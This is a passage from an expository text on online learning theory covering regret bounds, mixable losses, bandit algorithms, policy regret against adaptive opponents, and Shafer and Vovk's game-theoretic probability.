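For some losses, the regret need not grow with T. One example is log loss, which applies when the experts give probabilities, such as the chance of rain. A forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses −ln p. This loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when p is zero.

With log loss and η = 1, an expert's weight exp(−L) is the product of the probabilities that the expert gave to the outcomes so far. Exponential weights then coincides with Bayesian updating from a uniform prior over the experts. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence is the average of the probabilities that the N experts give to it, which is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking logarithms,

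regret ≤ ln N

on every sequence. For ten experts this is 2.3, whether there are ten rounds or ten million.

The argument uses Bayes's rule but does not assume that any expert is true. Suppose one expert gives rain a probability of 0.3 every day, another gives it 0.6, and the weather alternates daily between rain and sun for 1,000 days. The experts' total losses are 780.3 and 713.6. The mixture's is 714.3, which is ln 2 more than the better expert's. But a forecaster who noticed the alternation would have had almost no loss.

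The same calculation applies to a gambler who divides some money equally among ten experts and lets each bet its share. The gambler ends with at least a tenth of what the best expert would have had after betting the whole sum, whatever the odds.

The experts can also start with unequal weights. If expert i starts with weight πᵢ and the weights sum to 1, the regret relative to that expert is at most ln(1/πᵢ). The bound holds even if the list of experts is infinite.

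The mixture is nearly optimal. For log loss, the minimax forecaster gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any expert gives it. In the rain example with only one day to predict, the highest probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for sun, which add up to 1.3, so the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6/1.3 = 0.46. Its regret is ln 1.3 = 0.26 whether it rains or not, compared with up to 0.29 for the equal mixture, which gives rain a probability of 0.45. To compute the minimax forecast exactly, the learner must know T and sum over all possible sequences, which is often impractical.

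### Mixable losses and the aggregating algorithm

Vovk worked out which other losses allow a bound that doesn't grow with T. A loss is η-mixable if, for any predictions f₁, …, f_N and any weights q₁, …, q_N that sum to 1, there is a single prediction p such that, for every outcome y,

loss(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ qᵢ exp(−η × loss(fᵢ, y)).

Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps the same weights as before, but in each round it replaces the weighted average with a prediction p that satisfies this inequality. The right-hand side is the fall in ln W in that round, divided by η. The falls add up to at most ηL* + ln N over the game, so the regret is at most (ln N)/η. This proof doesn't use Hoeffding's lemma, so the bound has no ηT/8 term.

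For example, the squared loss (p − y)² with outcomes 0 and 1 is mixable for η up to 2. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a formula for the largest η in terms of the derivatives of the loss. For squared loss, this η is the minimum of 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 2 and occurs at p = 1/2.

Suppose one expert predicts 0 and has 90 per cent of the weight, and another predicts 1 and has the rest. With η = 2, the right-hand side is 0.045 for outcome 0 and 0.753 for outcome 1. The weighted average of the predictions is 0.1, which loses 0.81 if the outcome is 1 and so breaks the inequality. The aggregating algorithm predicts

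p = 1/2 + (1/4) ln(A₁/A₀),

where A₁ and A₀ are the sums Σ qᵢ exp(−2 × lossᵢ) for outcomes 1 and 0. Here p is 0.146, which loses 0.021 or 0.729, and both are within the limits. For squared loss, the weighted average needs η to be at most 1/2, and its regret bound is four times as high.

The absolute loss, the distance between p and y, is not mixable for any η.

| Loss, for outcomes 0 and 1 | Largest η for which it is mixable | Bound on regret | N = 10, T = 1,000 |
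|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | ln N | 2.3 |
| Squared | 2 | (ln N)/2 | 1.2 |
| Absolute | none | √((T/2) ln N) | 34 |

The difference arises because hedging lowers the expected loss under squared loss but not under absolute loss. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and the experts always predict 0 or 1. Under squared loss, a learner who predicts 1/2 loses 1/4 in every round, while the experts lose 1/2 on average, so an expert would have to be very lucky to match the learner. Under absolute loss, the learner loses 1/2 in every round, the same as the experts' average, so an expert who is even slightly lucky does better than the learner.

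Vovk also proved that, for mixable losses, no learner can improve on the constant in front of ln N when both N and T are large.

### The coin-flip lower bound

No learner can improve on √((T/2) ln N) in general, because some experts can do well by luck. Suppose Nature chooses every outcome by tossing a fair coin. Under the absolute loss, any prediction p then loses (p + (1 − p))/2 = 1/2 on average, so every learner has an expected total loss of T/2.

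Let each expert also toss a fair coin in every round to decide between 0 and 1. An expert's total loss has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of √T/2. When T is large, it is close to normally distributed, and the N totals are nearly independent. The largest of N independent standard normal variables is about √(2 ln N) on average when N is large. The best expert's expected loss is therefore about

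T/2 − (√T/2) × √(2 ln N) = T/2 − √((T/2) ln N).

The learner's expected regret is the difference, √((T/2) ln N). Some sequence of outcomes and advice must be at least as bad for the learner as the average, so the worst-case regret is at least this large. The upper and lower bounds have the same constant, so exponential weights is optimal in the limit of many rounds and many experts. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the coin tosses give an expected regret of about 24, so a better method might lower the guarantee from 34, but not below about 24.

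In the matching-pennies game, with one expert who always predicts 0 and another who always predicts 1, the expected regret under coin tosses is close to √(T/(2π)). Over 10,000 rounds this is about 40, while the simplified version of Hannan's method has a regret bound of 75.

### Minimax duality

The coin tosses in this proof reflect an exact connection between worst-case regret and expected regret under random outcomes. In *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) compared the learner with the best fixed prediction. They proved that, if the loss is convex and the set of predictions is compact, the smallest worst-case regret equals the expected regret under some worst random process, or a limit of such processes.

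The proof starts in the last round, after all earlier moves are fixed. The learner chooses a prediction, then Nature chooses an outcome. Suppose Nature may instead choose a probability distribution over outcomes. This gives it no advantage, because the expected regret can't exceed the regret from the worst outcome. But the expected regret is linear in Nature's choice and convex in the learner's, so the minimax theorem applies. Nature can therefore announce its distribution before the learner predicts without changing the value of the game. The same argument then applies to the round before, with the value of the last round included in the payoff, and so on back to the first round.

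In the resulting game, Nature first announces a joint distribution over all T outcomes. In each round, the learner makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss, given the distribution and the outcomes so far. The worst-case regret of the original game is the largest possible value of

E[sum of the lowest expected losses in each round − total loss of the best fixed prediction in hindsight].

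The maximizing distribution is a sequential form of Wald's least favourable prior.

Even a learner who knows the process has regret, because the benchmark is chosen after the outcomes are known. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the learner loses 500 on average, but the better of "always 0" and "always 1" loses only 487, because one side usually comes up more often. When the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, this regret is the amount by which a prediction fitted to the data looks better on those data than the best prediction really is, a gap statisticians know as overfitting.

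A process can vary a lot without being bad for the learner. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with absolute loss in which the outcome of round t is uniformly distributed between (t − 1)/T and t/T. A learner who knows this predicts the midpoint each time and loses 1/4 in total. The best fixed prediction is about 1/2, and it loses about T/4. The regret is large and negative because the learner can adjust each prediction to the pattern, while the benchmark stays fixed. The worst process has to be unpredictable and still allow one fixed choice to do well by luck.

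Wu and colleagues restate the result for problems in which Nature also presents an input, such as a patient's test results, before each prediction.

Finding the exact worst process is hard even with only a few experts. Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved a game with three experts that ends at a random time. They found that Nature should rank the experts by their gains so far, then flip a fair coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts gain. They conjectured that this "comb" strategy was asymptotically optimal for any number of experts. Later work showed that it is optimal for up to four experts, but not for five. With five, Nature should group the experts ranked first and third together, and the other three together.

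*On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that no fixed grouping by rank is optimal with six or more experts. The proof first considers situations where one expert is far ahead and shows that an optimal fixed grouping can pair the leader with at most one other expert. The solution for five experts then rules out every remaining grouping except first with third, and the paper shows that this one fails too. With six or more experts, the best grouping must therefore depend on the gaps between the experts as well as their order. The optimal strategy is still unknown.

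### Which infinite classes are learnable?

The bound √((T/2) ln N) is useless if N is infinite. Starting weights help if the experts can be listed, but many natural classes are too large to list. One example is the class of threshold rules, which has one expert for every w between 0 and 1. Expert w predicts 1 if the input x, also between 0 and 1, is at most w, and predicts 0 otherwise.

Nature can defeat any learner who competes with this class. It presents x = 1/2 and tosses a fair coin for the outcome. If the outcome is 1, thresholds above 1/2 are still correct, so the next input is 3/4. If it is 0, the next input is 1/4. Nature keeps halving the interval of correct thresholds. The learner is wrong in half the rounds on average, but some threshold is right in every round.

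Under log loss, the learner's regret is then at least ln 2 per round on average, or 693 after 1,000 rounds. Wu, Heidari and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Log-loss via Bayesian Algorithms*, contrast this with a learner who sees all the inputs in advance. On T known inputs, the thresholds produce at most T + 1 different lists of predictions. If the learner treats these lists as the experts, its regret is at most ln(T + 1), or 6.9 after 1,000 rounds.

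For yes-or-no experts, the Littlestone dimension measures how long Nature can keep up such a strategy. It is the largest d for which Nature has a plan for choosing d inputs, each depending on the outcomes so far, such that each of the 2ᵈ possible outcome sequences agrees with some expert. If there is no largest d, the dimension is infinite. A learner can make the average regret tend to zero on every sequence if and only if the dimension is finite. The dimension is at most log₂ N for N experts and infinite for the thresholds.

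A learner can guarantee few mistakes even when the class of experts is infinite. In one such class, each expert predicts 1 for one particular whole number and 0 for all others. The class has Littlestone dimension 1, because once an outcome of 1 has occurred, only one expert is still correct. If one of the experts is always right, a learner who predicts 0 until the first outcome of 1, and then follows the one expert still correct, makes at most one mistake.

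Sequential Rademacher complexity extends the idea to experts whose predictions are real numbers. Foster, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Adaptive Online Learning*, define it as follows. Let ε₁, …, ε_T be independent fair coin tosses with values +1 and −1, and let the input xₜ depend on the tosses before round t. The complexity of a class of experts is the largest possible value, over all such ways of choosing the inputs, of

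E[max over experts f of Σ εₜ f(xₜ)].

This complexity measures how well the best expert can match random noise. If the loss is convex and changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, some learner has an expected regret of at most 2L times this complexity.

With the halving strategy, some threshold predicts 1 after every toss of +1 and 0 after every toss of −1. The sum is then the number of +1s, which is T/2 on average, so the complexity grows in proportion to T and the bound is useless.

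Now suppose that the inputs are vectors of length at most 1 and each expert predicts the inner product of the input with its own fixed vector, also of length at most 1. The largest sum is the length of the vector Σ εₜxₜ. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected square of this length is at most T and the complexity is at most √T. Although this class is uncountable and the vectors may have any number of dimensions, the regret with absolute loss is at most 2√T, or about 63 for 1,000 rounds.

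### Thompson sampling against an adversary

Duality and sequential complexity show that a good learner exists, but they do not construct one. One way to construct a learner is to simulate the worst process, which gives the exact optimum in matching pennies. In each round, the learner's prediction is the probability that 1 would finish as the more frequent outcome if fair coin tosses decided all the rounds after the current one, counting a tie as one half. If 1 is ten ahead, the prediction is about 0.69 with 400 rounds left after the current one, and about 0.84 with 100 left. The regret is the same on every sequence, about 12.6 for 1,000 rounds.

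*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) generalizes this approach. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is best. Statisticians normally put the prior on fixed but unknown average rewards. An adversary's rewards may have no such averages, so Terenin and Negrea put the prior on the adversary's future moves.

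The learner sees the rewards of all N actions after every round. Before each round, it draws rewards for the rest of the game from the prior, given the past. It then adds these simulated rewards to the actual rewards so far and plays the action with the highest total.

The expected regret is the sum of prior regret and excess regret. Prior regret is what the learner would expect if the adversary followed the prior, and excess regret is the difference that arises because the actual adversary behaves otherwise. For the finite case, Terenin and Negrea use a prior under which every reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The prior regret is then at most σ√(2T ln N), and the excess regret is at most of order √(T ln N)/σ against any adversary whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. With a constant σ, the total is of order √(T ln N), the best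 possible rate.

The prior is false here, because draws from a normal distribution can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The guarantee also covers adversaries whose moves are not random.

However, a suitable prior alone doesn't provide a guarantee. Under this prior, every action has the same expected reward in every round, so every strategy has the same expected regret and is Bayes-optimal, even one that always plays the same action. The stallholder had the same problem when the probability of rain was 0.8. The bound on excess regret distinguishes Thompson sampling from the other Bayes-optimal strategies.

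With independent rewards, the simulated future is random noise, as in Hannan's method. Hannan's noise grows as the game goes on, but here the noise shrinks because fewer rounds are left to simulate. Earlier analyses of random smoothing did not allow for shrinking noise.

The method also extends to some infinite sets of actions. If the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, rewards lie between −β and β, and the rewards of two actions differ by at most λ times the distance between them, then a suitable prior gives regret of order β√(T log(1 + λ)). Under this prior, nearby actions have similar rewards.

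### The choice of experts

The main limitation of these guarantees is that a learner can have low regret and still perform poorly if all the experts are poor. If each of ten experts is wrong in half of 1,000 rounds, the bound allows the learner an expected 534 mistakes.

The usual reply is that the learner should include better experts, which raises the regret bound only slightly because the bound depends on ln N. There are four rules for predicting a binary digit from the one before it, and one of them predicts the opposite of the last digit. This rule makes at most one mistake on the alternating sequence. With these four experts and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most 26, so the learner makes at most 27 mistakes in expectation, instead of the roughly 500 possible with only "always 0" and "always 1" as experts.

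The guarantee weakens as the rules use more past digits. There are 2 to the power 2ᵏ rules that predict the next digit from the last k, so ln N doubles with each extra digit of memory. For 1,000 rounds, the bound on regret is 105 with five digits of memory and 596 with ten. Since random guessing loses only 500 on average, the guarantee for ten digits is worthless unless the game is much longer. The learner therefore has to decide which patterns are worth looking for, which requires some knowledge of the problem.

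Under log loss, a learner can use starting weights to cover every memory length instead of choosing one. It divides half of the initial weight among experts with one digit of memory, a quarter among those with two, and so on. Its loss bound is at most k ln 2 higher than that of a learner who knew the right memory length k from the start. But the learner still has to choose the starting weights, and the theory gives no more guidance on that than Wald's theorems gave on choosing a prior.

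## What changes when the environment reacts to the learner?

The learners in the last section saw the loss of every expert after each round. A driver who chooses one of several roads to work learns only how long that road took. The choice may also affect later trips, for example if other drivers or the road authority respond to it. Partial feedback slows learning but doesn't change what regret means. If the environment reacts, however, low hindsight regret may no longer be a useful goal.

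### Learning from one loss per round

In a K-armed adversarial bandit, named after slot machines, Nature sets a loss for each of K arms in every round. The learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's loss. The benchmark is still the best fixed arm.

Exp3, an algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, applies exponential weights to estimated losses. Each round has three steps.

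1. Pull an arm at random, in proportion to the weights.
2. Estimate the loss of that arm as its observed loss divided by the probability of pulling it. Estimate the loss of every other arm as zero.
3. Multiply each arm's weight by exp(−η × its estimated loss).

The division corrects for how rarely the learner sees an arm's loss. If an arm has a loss of 0.5 and the learner pulls it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The estimates are therefore right on average for every arm, including those the learner did not pull.

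They can be far above 1, however, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. The proof uses the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 instead, which leaves a term for the squared estimates. If arm k has loss ℓₖ and probability pₖ, the weighted average of the squared estimates has an expected value of

Σ pₖ × pₖ × (ℓₖ/pₖ)² = Σ ℓₖ² ≤ K.

This gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the best learning rate as η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), which makes the regret bound √(2KT ln K). With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 215, compared with 34 when the learner sees every loss. The number of arms matters much more here because the bound grows with √(K ln K) instead of √(ln K).

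No learner can do much better. Suppose that every arm but one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the remaining arm does so slightly more often. With ten arms and 100,000 rounds, the learner can try each arm 10,000 times on average. The observed frequency for each arm then has a standard deviation of 0.005, so an advantage of 0.01 is hard to detect, and missing it adds up to 1,000 to the regret. In general, with K arms and T rounds, an advantage of about √(K/T) is just too small to detect, and missing it adds about √(KT) to the regret. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses this argument to prove a lower bound of √(KT)/20. It also describes a method by Audibert and Bubeck that removes the logarithm from Exp3's bound, so the minimax rate is √(KT).

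### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,004. Against the moves the opponent actually made, always cooperating would have earned only 3 in total, so the defector has no hindsight regret. But a learner who cooperates in every round gets 3 each time, for a total of 3,000.

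| Learner's strategy | Total payoff | Hindsight regret | Shortfall from the best constant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Every learner with low hindsight regret does badly here. In each round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. A learner with hindsight regret R therefore cooperates at most R times, so the opponent cooperates at most R + 1 times. Over T rounds, the learner's total payoff is then at most T + 4(R + 1). Over a million rounds, Exp3 averages at most 1.04 per round.

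Hindsight regret compares the learner's action with alternatives one round at a time, keeping the opponent's moves fixed. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) calls low hindsight regret a relatively "modest" goal, since it only requires that no fixed arm be consistently better in these short-term counterfactuals.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a benchmark that includes the opponent's reactions. They write the loss in round t as a function ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) of all the learner's actions so far. This covers adaptive opponents, because the opponent can fix in advance how it will respond to every possible history. The two kinds of regret are then

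hindsight regret = E[Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − min over a of E[Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a)],

policy regret = E[Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − min over a of Σ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

They are equal if the opponent is oblivious. Against tit-for-tat, policy regret is the shortfall in the last column of the table.

A learner can even achieve low hindsight regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into setting every loss to 1 in the next round. A learner who keeps repeating that action loses 1 in every round after the first. Every fixed action, evaluated on the same losses, also loses 1 in each of those rounds, so the hindsight regret stays constant.

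### Irreversible actions

Low policy regret is impossible without some limit on how long a move can affect the opponent's behavior. Consider two environments, each with actions X and Y. In one, choosing X in the first round leads to "heaven", where the learner loses nothing from then on, and choosing Y leads to "hell", where it loses 1 in every later round. In the other, the effects are swapped.

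A learner who chooses X first with probability p has an expected loss of (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first environment and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so the learner's expected loss is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one environment. The right constant action loses nothing, so over 1,000 rounds every learner has a policy regret of at least 499.5 in one of the two environments. Its hindsight regret is zero in both, because after the first round all actions have the same loss.

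Such actions are called traps. After one round, the learner can identify its environment but can no longer use that information. Arora, Dekel and Tewari used the same idea to prove that, for every learner, some opponent with unbounded memory makes policy regret grow in proportion to T.

An opponent with a long memory can also defeat a particular learner without a trap. Exp3's probabilities depend only on its past observations, so the opponent can compute them and set each arm's loss equal to the probability of pulling it. The probabilities then converge to 1/K, and Exp3 keeps losing about 1/K per round. If the learner instead always pulled one arm, the Exp3 probability that the opponent computes for that arm would fall toward zero, and so would the learner's average loss.

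Positive results therefore assume that the learner can recover from mistakes. In reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment, a common assumption is that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Arora, Dekel and Tewari assumed that the opponent has bounded memory.

### Opponents with bounded memory

An opponent has memory m if each loss depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1. To learn against such opponents, Arora, Dekel and Tewari divided the game into blocks of τ rounds and ran Exp3 as if each block were a single round. The learner repeats one action throughout a block, and Exp3 receives only the block's average loss.

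Only the first m rounds of a block can reflect what the learner did in earlier blocks. Ignoring this effect costs at most m per block, or mT/τ in total. Exp3 now plays T/τ rounds, each of which counts τ times. With the version of its bound that the paper uses, √(7KT ln K),

policy regret ≤ √(7τKT ln K) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reveal more about how the opponent responds to an action, but leave Exp3 fewer chances to learn. The best block length is proportional to the cube root of T, which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

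For tit-for-tat and a million rounds, the block length that minimizes this bound is 74. Defecting throughout a block earns at most 5 in one round and 1 in each of the other 73, an average of 1.05, while cooperating throughout earns at least 2.95 on average, so the learner can now see that cooperating earns more. Because payoffs range from 0 to 5, the bound must be multiplied by 5, and the guaranteed expected average is then at least 2.79. Plain Exp3 gets at most 1.04. For 1,000 rounds, however, the guarantee is only about 0.95, less than a learner gets by always defecting.

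### Why information requires switching

The rate of T^(2/3) is nearly the best possible. The proof uses a learner that is penalized 1 each time it switches arms. This penalty depends only on the current and previous actions, so it requires a memory of 1.

Suppose that the losses of two arms rise and fall together at random, and that one arm's loss is always lower by a small gap ε. A learner who stays on one arm and sees its loss fall cannot tell whether this is the better arm or whether both losses have fallen. It can compare the arms only by switching. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why the learner does badly whether or not it makes the comparison. Suppose there are T rounds, ε is T^(−1/3), and each switch adds one unit of loss. Finding the better arm then takes about 1/ε² = T^(2/3) switches, and not finding it adds about εT to the learner's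 loss, which is also T^(2/3). With a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and the added loss is around 10,000 in either case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

That paper had to let the losses drift outside the range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) removed this flaw. Independent noise in each round would keep the losses within bounds, but a learner could average it out by staying on each arm for long stretches, with few switches. An ordinary random walk prevents this but drifts too far. Dekel and colleagues instead add each round's noise to the value of an earlier round, which they find by writing the round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. Round 12 (1100), for instance, builds on round 8 (1000). Each value is then a sum of at most log₂ T + 1 noise terms, so it rarely drifts far. Each switch also allows at most log₂ T + 1 useful comparisons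 between a round and the one it builds on. The resulting lower bound is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/log T.

If the learner sees the losses of all arms, the rate remains √T even with switching costs, because the learner can compare the arms without switching. Partial feedback therefore changes how regret grows with T when there are switching costs, rather than only how it depends on K, as it does without them. Dekel and colleagues also showed that an opponent can force any bandit algorithm with regret of order √T, including Exp3, to switch arms in a constant fraction of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

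A gap of a logarithmic factor remained until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the minimax rate is

K^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(log(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. Playing one arm throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to losses just before and after a switch, where the comparison between arms is most informative. The result applies to switching costs added to losses that an oblivious opponent has fixed, so it does not improve the guarantee against every opponent with bounded memory.

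### When the opponent is also learning

The tit-for-tat example shows that low hindsight regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that the two can conflict, but that the conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms with low hindsight regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect on its action probabilities, as is true of Exp3. If neither player reacts much to recent moves, it makes little difference whether the benchmark includes those reactions.

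This is a weak form of success. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting, and each earns an average payoff of about 1. Their policy regret over short deviations is low because neither responds quickly enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger benchmark, which compares the learner with alternative strategies that may react to past moves. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure and earn three times as much as two players who always defect. To make low regret possible, however, Liu and colleagues have to limit how fast the alternative strategy changes and how well it and the opponents remember the past.

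Limiting how many rounds players look back does not rule out traps, because the players' own moves can carry information forward. For example, an opponent may cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round. A single defection by the learner then traps it with an opponent who defects forever. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past moves decays exponentially. Under this assumption, an opponent who ever cooperates must have some chance of cooperating after any history, so no punishment is certain to last forever.

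### Games with persistent state

A Markov game has a state, such as the position on a board, and both players' moves affect the next state as well as the reward. If the game restarts after each episode of H moves, no mistake lasts forever, but learning can still be hopeless.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied a learner who sees the states and rewards but not the opponent's moves. They proved that, over T episodes, the regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight can be at least of order

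min(√(2^H × T), T).

The example works like a combination lock. A secret string of H bits stays the same in every episode. At each step, the learner sees one of two labels and picks one of two actions, and the correct action depends on the label and the next bit of the string. The learner gets the high reward at the end only if every action was correct. In each episode, the opponent randomly decides which label marks the correct path, so the labels do not reveal whether the learner has already made a mistake. The learner can judge its choices only by the final reward, so it has to treat the 2^H possible strings as separate arms of a bandit. The bound is therefore the bandit rate √(KT) with K = 2^H.

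With H = 30 there are about a billion strings, so regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been on the order of a billion. Yet each step has at most two states and two actions. The opponent doesn't need to react to the learner, since it can draw all the labels in advance. The problem is hard because the state carries the effect of each choice through the episode while hiding it from the learner.

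Tian and colleagues therefore compared their algorithm with the value of the game, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* likewise uses maximin regret to avoid the exponential bound. This kind of benchmark is less demanding, however. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) notes that, taken literally, Tian and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee low hindsight regret even if the opponent never changes its policy.

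Policy regret has similar problems in Markov games. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) showed that bounding the opponent's memory is no longer enough, even if the opponent follows one fixed rule for responding to the learner's policy. Such a rule may respond completely differently to two nearly identical policies, so in the worst case the learner has to try every policy. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. They therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and their algorithms then achieve policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

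*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this √T rate to games in which the learner sees only noisy signals of the state, provided that those signals are informative enough. The algorithm picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It keeps that policy for a stretch of episodes, but drops it early if new data rule out the model. A lower bound shows that the √T rate is the best possible.

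This is faster than the T^(2/3) rate for bandits because the opponent's response rule is assumed to be fixed. Once the learner has repeated a policy for m episodes, its expected reward stays constant, and the learner can measure it without switching back and forth. In Dekel and colleagues' construction, the losses of all arms keep drifting, so old measurements stop being useful.

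## How can probability be defined by a betting game?

Game-theoretic probability derives probabilities from a game in which one player announces prices and another bets at them, whereas regret bounds avoid probabilities by comparing a learner with experts. Glenn Shafer of Rutgers University and Vladimir Vovk, who also devised the aggregating algorithm, set out the game-theoretic approach in their book *Probability and Finance* (2001). In their game, Nature can choose any sequence of outcomes, as in Hannan's.

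### Probability as a price

Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla (2009), in *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games*, trace the idea to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654. Suppose Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles and have to stop when Peter needs one more win and Paul needs two. Each has an even chance of winning any round. Fermat imagined two more rounds, counted four equally possible results and found that Paul takes the prize in one of them, so Paul's fair share is 16. Pascal worked backwards. If Paul wins the next round, the players are level and Paul's position is worth 32. Before that round, Paul has an even chance of 32 or nothing, which is worth 16.

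Pascal's calculation also describes a way to bet. Someone with 16 pistoles can stake them all on Paul at even odds and, after a win, stake the resulting 32 on the next round. They end with 64 if Paul wins both rounds and nothing otherwise. Since 16 is a quarter of 64, a payoff of 1 costs 1/4. The probability of an event is then the price, when combining the bets on offer, of a payoff of 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

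### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Shafer and Vovk's basic game has three players. Forecaster sets prices, Skeptic bets, and Reality, their name for Nature, decides the outcomes. Skeptic starts with capital C₀ = 1, and each round t has three steps.

1. Forecaster announces a price pₜ between 0 and 1.
2. Skeptic chooses a number of tickets Mₜ, which may be fractional or negative.
3. Reality announces an outcome xₜ between 0 and 1. Each ticket costs pₜ and pays xₜ, so Skeptic's capital becomes Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + Mₜ(xₜ − pₜ).

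All players see every move. If xₜ is 1 for rain and 0 for sun, pₜ is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.3, a Skeptic who starts the day with 1 and buys one ticket ends it with 1.7 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. When Mₜ is negative, Skeptic sells tickets, which is a bet on sun.

A capital process is Skeptic's capital as a function of the moves so far. In the theorems below, Skeptic must never go into debt, however the other players move.

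Forecaster may be a scientific theory, a weather service or a market that sets opening prices. It does not need a plan for the whole game. Shafer and Vovk (2001, ch. 1) give the example of a weather forecaster who learns from experience and consults new maps every evening. This forecaster states a chance of rain for tomorrow but never forms a probability distribution over all possible future weather.

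The game resembles Wald's if Forecaster and Reality count as one opponent. But Skeptic's capital is not a suitable payoff, because Reality can stop it from growing by making every bet lose. As Shafer explains in *Comments on Professor Takeuchi's talk* (2010), each theorem uses a different payoff. Typically, Skeptic wins if it becomes rich or if the opponent's moves satisfy some condition, such as the prices being right on average. The theorem then gives Skeptic a strategy that always wins. Unlike Hannan's learner, Skeptic doesn't need to randomize, since it moves before Reality and hides nothing.

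### Cournot's principle

These theorems concern only what Skeptic can achieve. To connect the prices with the world, Shafer and Vovk add a non-mathematical assumption that a bettor who risks only the initial stake should not expect to multiply it greatly. If Skeptic turns 1 into 1,000 without risking debt, this is strong evidence that the prices were wrong.

The assumption is a betting version of Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's work of 1713. In 1843 Augustin Cournot added that probability theory connects to the world only through the prediction that such events will not happen. There was never an agreed threshold for "very small". Buffon treated a chance of 1 in 10,000 as negligible, and Émile Borel proposed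 1 in a million for human affairs.

John Venn objected in the nineteenth century that unlikely things do happen. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable, yet some sequence must occur. The condition "singled out in advance" excludes this example, since nobody named that sequence beforehand. The betting game includes this condition in its rules because Skeptic has to stake money before seeing the outcome. But a rare event named in advance can still occur, so a large capital for Skeptic is evidence against the prices but does not refute them.

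The principle gives no meaning to a single price of 0.3, because neither rain nor sun on one day would be surprising. Shafer and Vovk accept this and hold that probabilities far from 0 and 1 have meaning only as a group, through results such as the law of large numbers.

### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville, a French mathematician, showed in the 1930s how multiplying one's money is related to small probabilities. Suppose that the outcomes do have a probability distribution P and that each price is the expected value of the next outcome given the past. If Skeptic starts with 1 and never risks debt, then for every ε between 0 and 1,

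P(Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/ε) ≤ ε.

To prove this, let Skeptic stop betting as soon as its capital reaches 1/ε. Since xₜ − pₜ has an expected value of zero given the past, no bet changes the expected capital, which is still 1 after T rounds. The capital is never negative, and it is at least 1/ε if Skeptic has reached the target. Therefore

1 ≥ (1/ε) × P(Skeptic reaches 1/ε within T rounds).

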